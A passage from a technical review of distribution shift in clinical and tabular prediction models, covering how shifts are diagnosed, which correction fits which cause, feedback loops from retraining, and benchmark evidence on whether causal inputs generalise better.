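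The ranking is more reliable than the sizes. In seven of the eight entries in the table, the standard deviation is larger than the average, and the second experiment tested only one centre. Changing the annotator should not affect the images, yet acquisition was assigned 5.8% on the F1 score. The researchers suggest that annotators may have labelled different cases or changed their habits over time, but with so few patients, errors in the weights are also a likely cause.

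The printed formula for the weights raises another doubt because it uses only one classifier per mechanism, which takes a variable and its causes as input. To isolate a mechanism, Zhang and colleagues also need a classifier that takes the causes alone. Without it, the weight for annotation would also reflect changes in the images, so part of the share attributed to annotation at the new centre may be due to acquisition.

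The analysis also has no separate mechanism for the patients, although the paper names demographic change as a possible reason for failure. If patients at the fourth centre had more advanced disease, the method would probably attribute the effect to acquisition, and the hospital might harmonise its scanners needlessly. Gordaliza and colleagues acknowledge that they need a known graph and enough data to train the networks, and that they assume the mechanisms don't keep changing. They recommend synthetic experiments with known answers as the next step.

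### Identifying the type of shift automatically

A hospital that has just started using a model rarely has labels for its new images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method that distinguishes changes in prevalence from changes in the images without labels. They call any change in the images a covariate shift, whether it comes from the scanner or from the patients. The method compares new images with a reference set from the model's validation:

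1. Test whether the model's predictions have a different distribution, and whether the images do. A separate neural network, trained without labels, summarises each image for the second test.
2. If either test finds a shift, estimate the new prevalence from the model's predictions.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence, and compare the images again. If they no longer differ, report a prevalence shift.
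4. If the images still differ, check the predictions. If they differed at first but match after the resampling, report both types of shift. Otherwise, report only a covariate shift.

Suppose 10% of the reference patients have pneumonia and the method estimates that 30% of the new ones do. It draws a new reference set in which 30% have pneumonia. If the new images look like this set, the higher prevalence is enough to explain the difference. This reasoning depends on P(image | disease) staying the same. (The paper's formal definition of prevalence shift instead holds P(disease | image) fixed, which doesn't fit the procedure.)

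Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created shifts by changing the mix of real images, for example by including more women or more scans from one manufacturer, and repeated each test 200 times. The two tests in the first step detected different shifts. Comparing predictions detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of women in the X-ray data, because the models' predictions barely depended on sex. Comparing images missed more than half of the changes in prevalence. With 1,000 images, the two tests together detected over 80% of nearly every kind of shift.

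The method then named the type of shift correctly in most cases:

| True shift | Number of new images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and covariate together | 1,000 | 85% |

The method's accuracy on combined shifts varied by dataset. When prevalence and the scanner changed together, it was right every time on retinal images but only 77% of the time on one of the X-ray datasets.

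These are good results for a method that needs no labels, but it only had to distinguish three possibilities, and the researchers had created the shifts to fit them. The method can't separate a new scanner from a new group of patients, as Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge. In the kidney ultrasound trial, it might have reported a covariate shift, but it wouldn't have identified the file format as the cause. It also can't detect an annotation shift, because a hospital could change how it labels images without changing the images or the predictions.

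A change of scanner could also be mistaken for a combined shift. If the new scanner makes the model predict pneumonia more often, the method will estimate a higher prevalence and resample the reference set to match. The predictions may then agree while the images still differ, which is also the pattern a combined shift produces. A hospital that trusted the result might recalibrate the model for an increase in pneumonia that never happened. Testing a small sample of patients for the disease would show whether prevalence had really changed.

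### Shifts in patient records

The meaning of an entry in a patient record can also change, which Butler and colleagues call a definition-level shift. The official criteria for sepsis changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, so a model trained on the old labels predicts a different condition from the one now called sepsis. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so earlier cases appear in the records as pneumonia or respiratory distress.

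Better diagnosis can make treatment seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose 90% of patients with early-stage cancer and 30% with late-stage cancer survive for five years. A more sensitive scan then finds hidden spread in some early-stage patients, who have a 60% chance of survival, so doctors move them to the late-stage group. Average survival rises in both groups, although no patient's prospects have changed. Oncologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. In data with only stage and survival, it would look like a change in P(survival | stage).

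Wan and colleagues offer a checklist for comparing the dataset behind a clinical model with a new one. It follows the steps by which researchers build a dataset, and asks whether each was the same in both:

- the criteria for including and excluding patients
- the proportions in which the researchers sampled different groups of eligible patients
- the processes that introduce errors into the measurement of inputs and outcomes
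- the reasons why values are missing

The steps can interact, and one observed difference may come from several of them. A change in the distribution of an input could be due to new equipment or to new eligibility criteria that admit sicker patients. Wan and colleagues add that two datasets can look alike even though the processes behind them differ. Conversely, a model's error varies between small test sets by chance even when nothing has shifted.

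An example from Wan and colleagues shows why it helps to ask how patients reached the dataset. Researchers developed a rule for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, among patients referred to hospital. The rule had lower sensitivity (the proportion of clots it detected) and lower specificity (the proportion of patients without a clot whom it cleared) in primary care. Wan and colleagues present this as a change in prevalence, since fewer patients in primary care have a clot.

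The difference in prevalence can't be the whole explanation. Sensitivity depends only on patients with a clot, and specificity only on patients without one, so neither would change if only prevalence differed. P(symptoms | disease) must also have changed, probably because of how patients are referred. Doctors send patients to hospital partly because of their symptoms, so those who arrive with a clot have more obvious signs than those who stay in primary care. Adjusting the model for a lower prevalence would correct only part of the error.

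Matching patients on recorded characteristics may not solve the problem either. Wan and colleagues describe research on sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The researchers matched people from the general population to a sleep clinic's patients on every measured characteristic, but prediction still didn't work equally well in the two groups. The records didn't include everything that leads a doctor to refer someone to a sleep clinic. A selection diagram would show these missing factors as a hidden variable that affects both referral and the disorder.

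### Fishbone diagrams and causal graphs

In quality improvement, hospital staff list the possible causes of a failure in a fishbone diagram, with the problem at the head and the causes grouped by category along the bones. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) adapts the diagram to a hypothetical model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. The head is a drop in the model's performance, and the main categories are changes in the outcome, in the inputs and in the relation between them. Staff can subdivide these categories, for instance by grouping signals that come from the same device.

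Staff turn to the diagram once they know that something unusual has happened. Quality-improvement teams distinguish common-cause variation, the ordinary errors that a process always makes, from special-cause variation, which signals a change in the process. For example, the manufacturer of the warning system might specify that 95% of its blood-pressure predictions fall within 5 units of the true value. Errors within that specification need no explanation. A control chart plots the error over time with limits for its normal range, and staff look for a cause when the error crosses a limit. Feng, Phillips and colleagues also suggest that the team responsible for the model join the hospital's mailing lists, so that it hears about new policies in advance.

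Fishbone diagrams have much in common with causal graphs, but every bone leads to the head, which represents the problem being explained, so the diagram doesn't show how the causes affect one another. Suppose the hospital adopts a new guideline for treating low blood pressure. Patients receive different drugs, the drugs alter the readings that the model uses, and fewer patients have a dangerous episode. On a fishbone diagram, staff might enter this as three problems, one under inputs, one under outcomes and one under the relation between them. A causal graph would show that one mechanism changed, P(drugs | patient's condition), and that the other changes followed from it.

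Nurses, doctors and technicians can draw a fishbone diagram together in a meeting without needing data or having to agree on the direction of any arrow. The diagram can also include causes that nobody measures or that are hard to describe formally, such as professional norms or a shortage of staff on night shifts.

A hospital can therefore use the fishbone diagram to list possible causes, then draw a causal graph of those its records cover. In the example, it would add the guideline's date and each patient's drugs to the graph. Causes without data should stay on the list in case the graph doesn't explain the drop.

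## Which correction fits which cause?

A team that knows why a model's performance dropped can either undo the change that caused the drop or adapt the model to it. For example, the team can repair a failed table join, but it can't control the ages of a hospital's patients, so if those change, it has to adapt the model.

| Diagnosed cause | Correction | Data it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
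| Patient mix | Reweight source cases to resemble the target, or collect more cases of the kinds that the source lacks | Inputs from the target, and outcomes for any added cases | Few source cases resemble the target, or P(Y given X) has changed too |
| Prevalence | Rescale the predicted risks with Bayes' rule and reset the decision threshold | An estimate of the new prevalence | The inputs cause the disease, or the disease now looks different |
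| Measurement or acquisition | Restore the old settings, or convert new measurements to the old scale | Readings of similar cases from both devices | The conversion also removes real differences between patients |
| Annotation practice | Agree on one labelling rule and relabel cases | Some cases labelled under both rules | The agreed rule is consistent but wrong |
| Pipeline fault | Repair the faulty step and recalculate the affected records | Pipeline logs and raw inputs | The team has already retrained the model on the faulty data |
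| Changed relation between causes and outcome | Recalibrate or refit the model on recent cases | New outcomes from the target | There are too few cases, or the model's own use has altered the outcomes |
| Hidden confounder | Record it, or a proxy for it, and refit the model with the new input | The new variable alongside outcomes | The proxy is weak, or its link to the confounder changes |

A statistical label such as "change in P(Y|X)" is often too coarse to identify the right correction. Cai and colleagues list measurement error, changes in behaviour and unrecorded confounders as possible causes of such a change, and each has a different correction. For an unrecorded confounder, they suggest looking for extra inputs that make the relation between inputs and outcome similar again in the two settings, as education did in their employment example.

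The wrong correction may do nothing or make the model worse. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that adjusting a model for prevalence when the images have changed can drastically degrade its predicted risks. Harmonising images helps with a new scanner but fails if the change is in prevalence.

When the relation between causes and outcome has changed, the team also has to decide how much of the model to replace. Feng, Phillips and colleagues distinguish three levels of updating. Recalibration only maps the old predicted risks to new ones. Revision combines the old prediction with a few variables that are prone to shift. Refitting trains a new model. A more extensive update can correct more complicated changes, but it is more likely to fit noise. In medicine, data tend to accumulate slowly, so simple updates are often highly effective.

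### One rise in prevalence, two correct answers

Suppose the prevalence of a disease among a clinic's patients rises from 10% to 30%, and a model trained before the rise estimates a patient's risk at 0.40. Whether that estimate is still right depends on the direction of causation between the disease and the model's inputs.

First suppose that the disease produces the findings the model uses. Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease for a patient with findings x:

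P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] · [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the prevalence. If only the prevalence has changed, from p₀ to p₁, the ratio P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0) is the same in the source and the target. Dividing the target's equation by the source's cancels it and leaves

new odds = old odds · [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

A risk of 0.40 means odds of 0.40/0.60 = 0.667. The prevalence odds rise from 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 to 0.30/0.70 = 0.429, a factor of 3.857. The patient's new odds are 0.667 · 3.857 = 2.571, which is a risk of 2.571/3.571 = 0.72.

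Suppose instead that the model uses risk factors that cause the disease, and that the clinic's patients now have more of them. Each patient's risk still depends on the risk factors in the same way, so 0.40 was already correct. Prevalence has risen because more patients are at high risk.

To see what the adjustment does in each situation, suppose the model gives only two scores, 0.40 and 0.05, and the clinic sees 2,100 patients before and after the change.

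| | Source | Only prevalence changed | More risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients scored 0.40 | 300 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share of them with the disease | 40% | 72% | 40% |
| Patients scored 0.05 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 600 |
| Share of them with the disease | 5% | 17% | 5% |
| Patients with the disease | 210 | 630 | 630 |

If only the prevalence changed, the unadjusted model predicts 280 cases when there are 630, and the adjustment corrects this exactly. If instead the patients have more risk factors, the unadjusted model correctly predicts 630 cases, and the adjusted one predicts 1,181. A clinic that used the adjusted model to treat everyone with a risk above 50% would then treat 1,500 people whose true risk is 40%.

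The area under the ROC curve can't reveal this mistake, because the adjustment raises every risk but keeps patients in the same order.

A better check is to compare the average prediction with the new prevalence before adjusting anything. In the example, the average prediction is 13% if only the prevalence changed and 30% if the patients have more risk factors. When the average already matches the prevalence, the adjustment is probably a mistake. But the prevalence has to come from testing or medical records, because estimates based on the model's predictions assume that P(X|Y) has stayed the same.

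*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) turns the adjustment into a procedure for medical images. The user first confirms that the disease causes the image's appearance, then estimates the new prevalence. The model is then recalibrated on labelled source data, with each case weighted by the new frequency of its class divided by the old one. In the example above, patients with the disease would get a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3 and the others 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. The procedure needs no labelled images from the target.

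Temperature scaling, the most popular recalibration method, can't make this correction. Multiplying the odds by 3.857 adds 1.35 to their logarithm, but temperature scaling only divides the model's raw scores by a constant. Godau and colleagues therefore fit an added term as well.

The researchers tested the procedure on 30 classification tasks. Classes were equally common in the source data, but in the target data some were up to ten times as common as others. The calibration error, which measures how far predicted risks are from actual frequencies, stayed close to zero. The loss from wrong decisions was on average 25% lower than without recalibration. Decision thresholds tuned on source data did not carry over to the new prevalences.

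These results show that the correction works when its assumption is true. Each shift came from resampling images within classes, so the appearance of each class could not change. Teams may be skipping the correction even where it applies. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

### The intensive-care case

Zhang and colleagues diagnosed a distribution shift and then corrected for it in a simulated deployment. They used eICU, a public database of 200,859 intensive-care records from 208 hospitals across the United States. They trained a model to predict death from vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details at four hospitals in the Midwest, then applied it to four hospitals in the South. To imitate a team that had recently started using a model, they assumed that only 250 cases from the South were available. They took the causal graph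 from earlier work that applied causal discovery to this database.

They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower scores are better. The score was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of the increase, or 29.5%, to the change in P(age). A plot of the ages showed that the South had many more older patients. The researchers then added older patients to the Midwestern training data and fitted a new model. Performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

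The new model also did better in the South than two models retrained in the ordinary way, one on data from both regions and one on Southern data alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of Southern cases.

However, the researchers had introduced the age shift themselves. Earlier work had found only small drops in performance between these regions, so they reduced the share of older patients in the Midwestern training data by keeping 67% of the records and making patients under 63, the median age, five times as likely to be selected as the rest. The correction therefore undid their own change, and the missing patients were readily available. A real hospital would have to find such patients elsewhere and wait for their outcomes.

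This example is still useful evidence that attribution can detect a known shift among several others and lead to a suitable correction, but only weak evidence that this approach generally beats retraining. With several thousand Southern cases instead of 250, retraining on them might have done as well or better.

The gap also shrank by 36.6% of 0.0366, or about 0.013, which is more than the 0.0108 assigned to age. The two amounts can differ because an attribution keeps the model fixed and changes the data, while the correction produced a new model.

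### Choosing what to fix first

A cause's share of the drop doesn't measure how much correcting for it would help, so the largest share isn't a reliable guide to what to correct first. In the gas example, the weather added 0.125 to the loss and the insulation added 0.375. Reweighting the source data towards cold days would produce the same forecast, so it wouldn't reduce the loss. Refitting the forecast to insulated homes would remove the whole extra loss of 0.50.

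Corrections also tend to differ more in effort than causes differ in their share of the performance loss. In the kidney ultrasound trial, saving the images in another format recovered most of the lost performance without new labels. A change in how a disease appears on scans might reduce accuracy less but require thousands of newly annotated images to correct. Given that difference in effort, it would make sense to correct the format first even if it accounted for less of the loss.

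Some causes are outside anyone's control, such as an ageing population, and others are improvements. If a new treatment halves the death rate, a model trained on older records will overestimate the risk of death, and the treatment may well account for the largest share of the extra loss. The team has to update the model rather than withdraw the treatment, and it may first have to wait for enough outcomes under the new treatment.

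In Zhang and colleagues' case, the available corrections affected the choice of what to correct. It was easy to add more older patients, but less clear what to do about the vital signs. Once age no longer mattered much, they named P(vital signs | age, demographics) as a more important remaining cause. They suggested generating artificial data or reweighting specific cases, but tried neither.

Teams should therefore rank the available corrections by expected gain and cost, instead of ranking the causes. Leest and colleagues do this for pipeline faults by estimating the gain from each repair. For other causes, a team can test each correction on target cases with known outcomes, if it has enough to keep some out of the training data.

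### Does diagnosis beat routine retraining?

Many teams skip the diagnosis and retrain the model on newer data, which has a good record when outcome data are plentiful. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to correct degraded medical models, describes simulations of sepsis prediction through events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Retrained models did better than unchanged ones, and retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone. According to the review, retraining needs good labels and full validation each time, which may not be feasible in a busy clinic. When labels are scarce, it suggests fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a smaller amount of new data.

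Even a team that always retrains has to decide which data to use. Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that a model retrained only on recent cases can lose what it learned from earlier ones, while a model retrained on everything may adapt too slowly. Diagnosing the cause of the shift helps the team choose. If only the patient mix has changed, the team should keep the old cases, because they still show the right relation between inputs and outcome. If that relation has changed, training on old cases gives the model a rule that no longer applies.

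Few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare diagnosis-led correction with routine retraining. The most direct comparison is the insurance study by Singh and colleagues, in which a targeted update did slightly better overall than full retraining. Among people the original model had served adequately, the group that full retraining harmed most had an area under the ROC curve of 41.8% after full retraining (95% interval 24.6–59.2%), which is worse than chance, and 66.4% after the targeted update (46.8–83.6%). These intervals are very wide, and the comparison is biased towards the targeted update because the researchers selected this group for its poor results under full retraining. The study still shows that an update can improve average performance while making predictions worse for some people.

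A finance study, *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025), kept a 2006 credit model and added a layer of readable rules to correct its predictions for 2010. The old model badly underestimated defaults among people with low credit scores, and the rules brought its predictions close to the actual rates. The combination approached the performance of a fully retrained model but was not meant to match it. Its advantage is that the rules show lenders which borrowers' risks have changed.

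An earlier robotics study, *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024), used the cause of a shift to choose between two actions. It simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. One monitor watched the camera images, and another watched the system's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading. A degraded camera should change only the images, and the remedy is to replace it. An unfamiliar airport should change both the images and the estimates, and the remedy is to collect data there and retrain with more weight on the new cases. The paper reports that choosing the action by cause gave better results than a generic response. But the test had only two possible causes, each with a known remedy, and a hospital rarely has so few to consider.

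The wider literature offers little more guidance on choosing a correction. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (2024), which proposes systems that diagnose a failure and choose their own adaptation, points out that attribution research has aimed to explain failures, not to adapt models. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The review lists corrective responses as one of six areas that need work.

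On this evidence, retraining is a reasonable default for a team that has plenty of recent, correctly recorded outcomes and expects conditions to stay the same. Diagnosis is more useful when target outcomes are scarce or the data themselves are faulty. A model retrained during a pipeline fault is likely to fail again when someone repairs the pipeline.

### Retraining on data the model has influenced

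Retraining is most dangerous when clinicians act on the model's predictions, because their actions change the outcomes the next model learns from. Feng, Phillips and colleagues give the example of a system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If staff respond to an alert by giving fluids and no episode follows, no one can tell from the record whether the alert was wrong or the fluids worked.

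Suppose the system correctly gives 200 patients a risk of 40% and another 800 a risk of 5%, and sends an alert for any risk above 20%. Without treatment, 80 of the high-risk patients would have an episode. Staff treat everyone with an alert, which prevents three quarters of these episodes, so 20 occur.

The recorded risk in the high-risk group is now 10%, and the model appears to overestimate it fourfold. Its area under the ROC curve falls from 0.77 to 0.57, although neither the model nor the patients have changed. Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that a more effective system will seem to degrade faster.

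If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new model will predict a 10% risk for the high-risk group. That is below the threshold, so the alerts will stop, staff will no longer treat these patients in advance, and the number of episodes will return to 80. Retraining again would return the predicted risk to 40% and bring the alerts back. Recalibration would do the same harm because it fits the predictions to the same records.

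The new model correctly estimates the risk for patients under current care, including any treatment that an alert sets off, but staff need to know the risk if they do nothing. A causal graph shows the difference with arrows from the prediction to the treatment and from the treatment to the outcome. If the team left the treatment out of the diagnosis, they would find a change in P(Y|X), which would suggest refitting the model.

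Adding the treatment to the model's inputs doesn't work in this example because staff treated every high-risk patient, so the records contain no untreated high-risk patients to learn from. If staff had left some untreated, the hospital could try to adjust for the differences between treated and untreated patients, but it would need records of whatever led staff to treat one patient and not another. Feng, Phillips and colleagues add that in continual monitoring, the assumptions behind such an adjustment must hold at every point in time.

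Statistically, the best solution is to withhold predictions from a random selection of patients. If the hospital did this for one in ten of the high-risk group, 20 patients would receive no alert, and about 8 of them would have an episode. This would give an estimate of 40% with a standard error of 11 percentage points, but alerts would have prevented about 6 of those episodes. A more precise estimate would require withholding alerts from more patients, which would lead to more preventable episodes. Feng, Phillips and colleagues say that the ethics of this approach need examination and that no definitive solution exists. Records from before the system went live avoid the ethical problem, but they become less relevant as patients and treatments change.

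A model can also influence what people record without affecting anyone's care. Whether a patient has delirium is partly a matter of judgement, and an assessor who has seen a high predicted risk may be more likely to diagnose it. Researchers updating one delirium model therefore hid its predictions from the assessors. Similarly, police who patrol a neighbourhood because of a model's predictions record more crime there. Feng, Phillips and colleagues cite work showing that repeatedly retraining a model on such records can keep officers returning to the same places whatever the true crime rate.

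## Do models built on causes hold up better than models that use every correlation?

The corrections described so far come after a model's performance has dropped. A more ambitious idea is to build a model that keeps its performance when the distribution shifts. P(Y | direct causes of Y) stays the same as long as no intervention acts directly on Y, so a model that uses only direct causes should keep working. In the lung cancer example, such a model would ignore weight loss, so a change in screening wouldn't affect it, but it would also lose the information that this symptom provides.

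### The alternatives

The simplest alternative is to pool the data from every source environment, give the model all the inputs and minimise its average loss. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation. The model can use any correlation that improves prediction, whatever its origin.

Other methods, such as importance weighting and DANN, adapt the model by matching input distributions. They need inputs but not outcomes from the target setting, and they fail if cases with similar features have different outcomes in the two settings, as happened with the satellite images.

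Invariant predictors look for a relation between inputs and outcome that is the same in every source environment. Invariant causal prediction does this by testing sets of recorded variables, which is useless for images, where no single pixel is a cause of anything. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, instead learns a feature extractor φ and a classifier f together. Reddy and colleagues summarise its objective as

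minimise Σ Rₑ(f(φ(X))), provided that f is the best classifier for the features φ(X) in every environment e

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. In the earlier example of the skin clinics, where one marks mainly suspicious lesions and the other marks them all, no classifier that relies on marks can be the best at both. IRM therefore has to learn features that leave the marks out, but it can do so only if the training data include both clinics.

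Two related methods also compare losses between environments. Risk extrapolation adds a penalty for the variance of the losses Rₑ, and group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest Rₑ.

### Why causes are the safest choice in the worst case

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example about skin cancer that shows both the appeal of causal inputs and their cost. Let Y be the severity of the disease, X₁ and X₂ two causes, such as genetic risk and sun exposure, and X₃ and X₄ two symptoms:

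Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

In the source, the two causes and the three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from the causes alone is X₁ + X₂, with an average squared error of 1. The best prediction from all four inputs is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3, which lowers the error to 1/3.

Now suppose that someone can set the four inputs to any values a₁ to a₄. The symptoms then no longer depend on the disease. A linear predictor with coefficients b₁ to b₄ has an average squared error of

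[(1 − b₁)a₁ + (1 − b₂)a₂ − b₃a₃ − b₄a₄]² + 1

Unless b₁ = b₂ = 1 and b₃ = b₄ = 0, some choice of values makes the bracket as large as you like. The causal predictor is the only one whose error has an upper limit, which is 1.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the general theorem, which they take from Meinshausen (2018). Among all the predictors in a class, the one with the true causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case loss over all interventions that set the inputs. The theorem requires that:

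- the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome
- the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same
- the shift is an intervention on the inputs, of any size
- the class of predictors can represent the true mechanism, which adds independent noise to a function of the causes.

A team that wants to learn the causal coefficients from ordinary source data also needs accurate measurements of the causes, and no hidden confounder.

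A model that leaves out even one direct cause loses the guarantee. If it uses only X₁ and the average of X₂ rises by t, its error is 2 + t², which grows without limit as t increases. Invariant causal prediction can lead a team to build such a model. Kostin and colleagues suppose that only the distribution of X₁ differs between two source environments. Every set of inputs that contains X₁ then passes the invariance test, so the procedure reports only X₁ as a cause. X₁ is a cause, but a model that uses it alone fails once X₂ shifts. In the same example, IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO all return the ordinary model with four inputs, because nothing in the source data shows that a symptom might change.

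Even if every condition holds, the theorem doesn't promise the best predictions in any particular target. Suppose that in the target the averages of X₁, X₂ and X₃ each rise by t for reasons of their own, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. For example, X₃ might be a symptom that looks different on different skin tones. The errors are:

| Shift t | All four inputs | Causes and X₄ | Causes only |
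|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model that uses every input beats the causes-only model until t reaches 2.45, which is more than one standard deviation of X₃. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the same point about mild shifts appears in earlier theoretical work.

The model in the third column is also invariant, and has half the error of the causal one. Kostin and colleagues explain that when there is no hidden confounder, the best invariant model excludes only those effects of the outcome whose mechanisms change, and anything that depends on those effects. So even by causal reasoning, a team that knows which mechanisms have changed shouldn't restrict its model to causes.

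### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Nastl and Hardt tested causal inputs on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most of the tasks came from the TableShift benchmark. Each dataset divided naturally into environments, such as regions, schools or types of insurance, and the researchers kept at least one out of the training data to serve as the target.

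They sorted the inputs by reading the research on each subject and consulting a medical practitioner about the intensive-care data. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider set of "arguably causal" inputs added those that plausibly affect the outcome, including ones that the outcome may also affect. For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. The researchers classed some of the remaining inputs as effects of the outcome. Two of the tasks looked like this:

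| | Diabetes | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Has a diagnosis of diabetes | Has a high income |
| Environments | Racial groups | US regions, with New England as the target |
| All inputs | 25 | 23 |
| Arguably causal inputs | 17 | 15 |
| Causal inputs | 4 (education, former smoking, sex, marital status) | 4 (age, sex, race, place of birth) |
| Effects of the outcome | 6, including high blood pressure and heart disease | 3, including enrolment in Medicaid |

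For each set of inputs, the researchers trained a wide range of models, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods that match distributions, and tuned them on source data only.

In all 16 tasks, models with every input had the highest accuracy in both the source and the target, allowing for statistical error. Models with the arguably causal inputs were more accurate than those with the causal inputs in every task. Models with every input also tended to lose less accuracy between source and target, and their drop was significantly smaller than that of the causal models in seven tasks. The causal models had the smaller drop only in predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

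The results are more surprising for the five tasks with inputs that are effects of the outcome. On their own, these inputs predicted no better in the source than always guessing the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target. Yet adding them to the causal inputs improved target accuracy in all five.

Special-purpose causal methods didn't help either. Nastl and Hardt could run IRM, risk extrapolation and three similar methods on eight tasks, and none did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal inputs. Causal discovery algorithms rarely found any causes. In the diabetes data, two of these algorithms returned high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although the researchers had classed it as an effect.

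The researchers also checked whether mistakes in sorting the inputs could explain the result. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of inputs in most tasks. Only one task had sets that clearly did better than using every input. In that task, which was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, accuracy at new schools improved when the model was not given the skill the question tested. That skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly, so this exception doesn't favour causal inputs.

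### How much do these results count against causal inputs?

The comparison with the narrow causal set is weaker than it looks. In seven tasks, models using only that set did little more than predict the more common outcome. In the two intensive-care tasks, Nastl and Hardt classed only five of the 7,491 inputs as causal. For deaths in hospital, these were basic facts such as the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. A model is unlikely to predict deaths in intensive care well without vital signs, which were only in the arguably causal set. The theorem requires all direct causes, but the narrow set includes only near-certain ones, and Nastl and Hardt accept that this strict rule may exclude real causes.

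The wider set is therefore a fairer test. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks and reported the average accuracy in the target, in per cent:

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

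With boosted trees, the most accurate method, the arguably causal inputs added 6.8 percentage points and the rest only 0.3. Three of the other methods were slightly more accurate without the rest. Accuracy also fell by nearly the same amount between source and target for the two larger sets, by 8.1 and 8.2 points with boosted trees, compared with 11.3 for the causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt likewise found no clear difference in this loss between the two larger sets in 15 of their 16 tasks. These averages come from five random settings of each method, without tuning, so they probably understate how well IRM and risk extrapolation can perform.

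This evidence suggests that a team will usually lose a lot of accuracy if it keeps only the inputs that are certain to be causes, and will lose or gain little if it discards only the inputs that are clearly non-causal. Neither result supports the idea that causal inputs make a model more robust.

Nastl and Hardt argue that the theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, though they don't claim to have refuted the theorem. They also argue that it is now up to supporters of causal methods to produce real benchmarks where those methods succeed. They add that their results would not surprise social scientists, because causal effects differ from place to place. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved results in Tennessee, but much less so in California.

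They also suggest why a model with every input might work so well. If the environments are reweighted versions of one another, they argue, the best classifier in one is the best in all, so the team should approximate it as closely as possible. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs (covariate shift). If the weights depend on the outcome, as in the two clinics with different rates of lung cancer, the best prediction for the same patient differs between clinics.

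### Were the causal inputs stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three tasks where causal inputs had done especially badly. Nastl and Hardt's appendix shows how much each input's relation to the outcome changed between source and target. This relation changed most for many of the inputs labelled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many of those labelled non-causal. Machlanski and colleagues argue that it is therefore no surprise that a model gains from using every input. They conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that hidden confounders were present.

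A third possibility is that the relation between one cause and the outcome changes because another cause has shifted. In the skin cancer example, if people get more sun, the disease becomes more severe on average at every level of genetic risk. This changes P(Y | X₁) but not P(Y | X₁, X₂), and genetic risk is still a cause. An input can therefore be correctly labeled a cause even if its individual relation to the outcome is unstable, but a model shouldn't rely on it without the other causes. This supports Nastl and Hardt's view that the conditions of the theorem were not met.

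Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which Y depended on a causal input x and other inputs r:

Y = a·x + s·b·r + noise

In the source, s was 1. The model with every input did better when s was also 1 in the target, and the model with only x did better when s was −1. With a single r of variance 1, independent of x, and with b = 1 and noise of variance 1, the model with only x has an error of 2 in both cases. The model with both inputs has an error of 1 if the sign stays the same and 5 if it reverses. However, r is a direct cause of Y in this simulation, because it appears in the equation that produces Y, and changing s changes that mechanism. The experiment therefore shows that an unstable input can harm a model, but not that the stable inputs are the causes.

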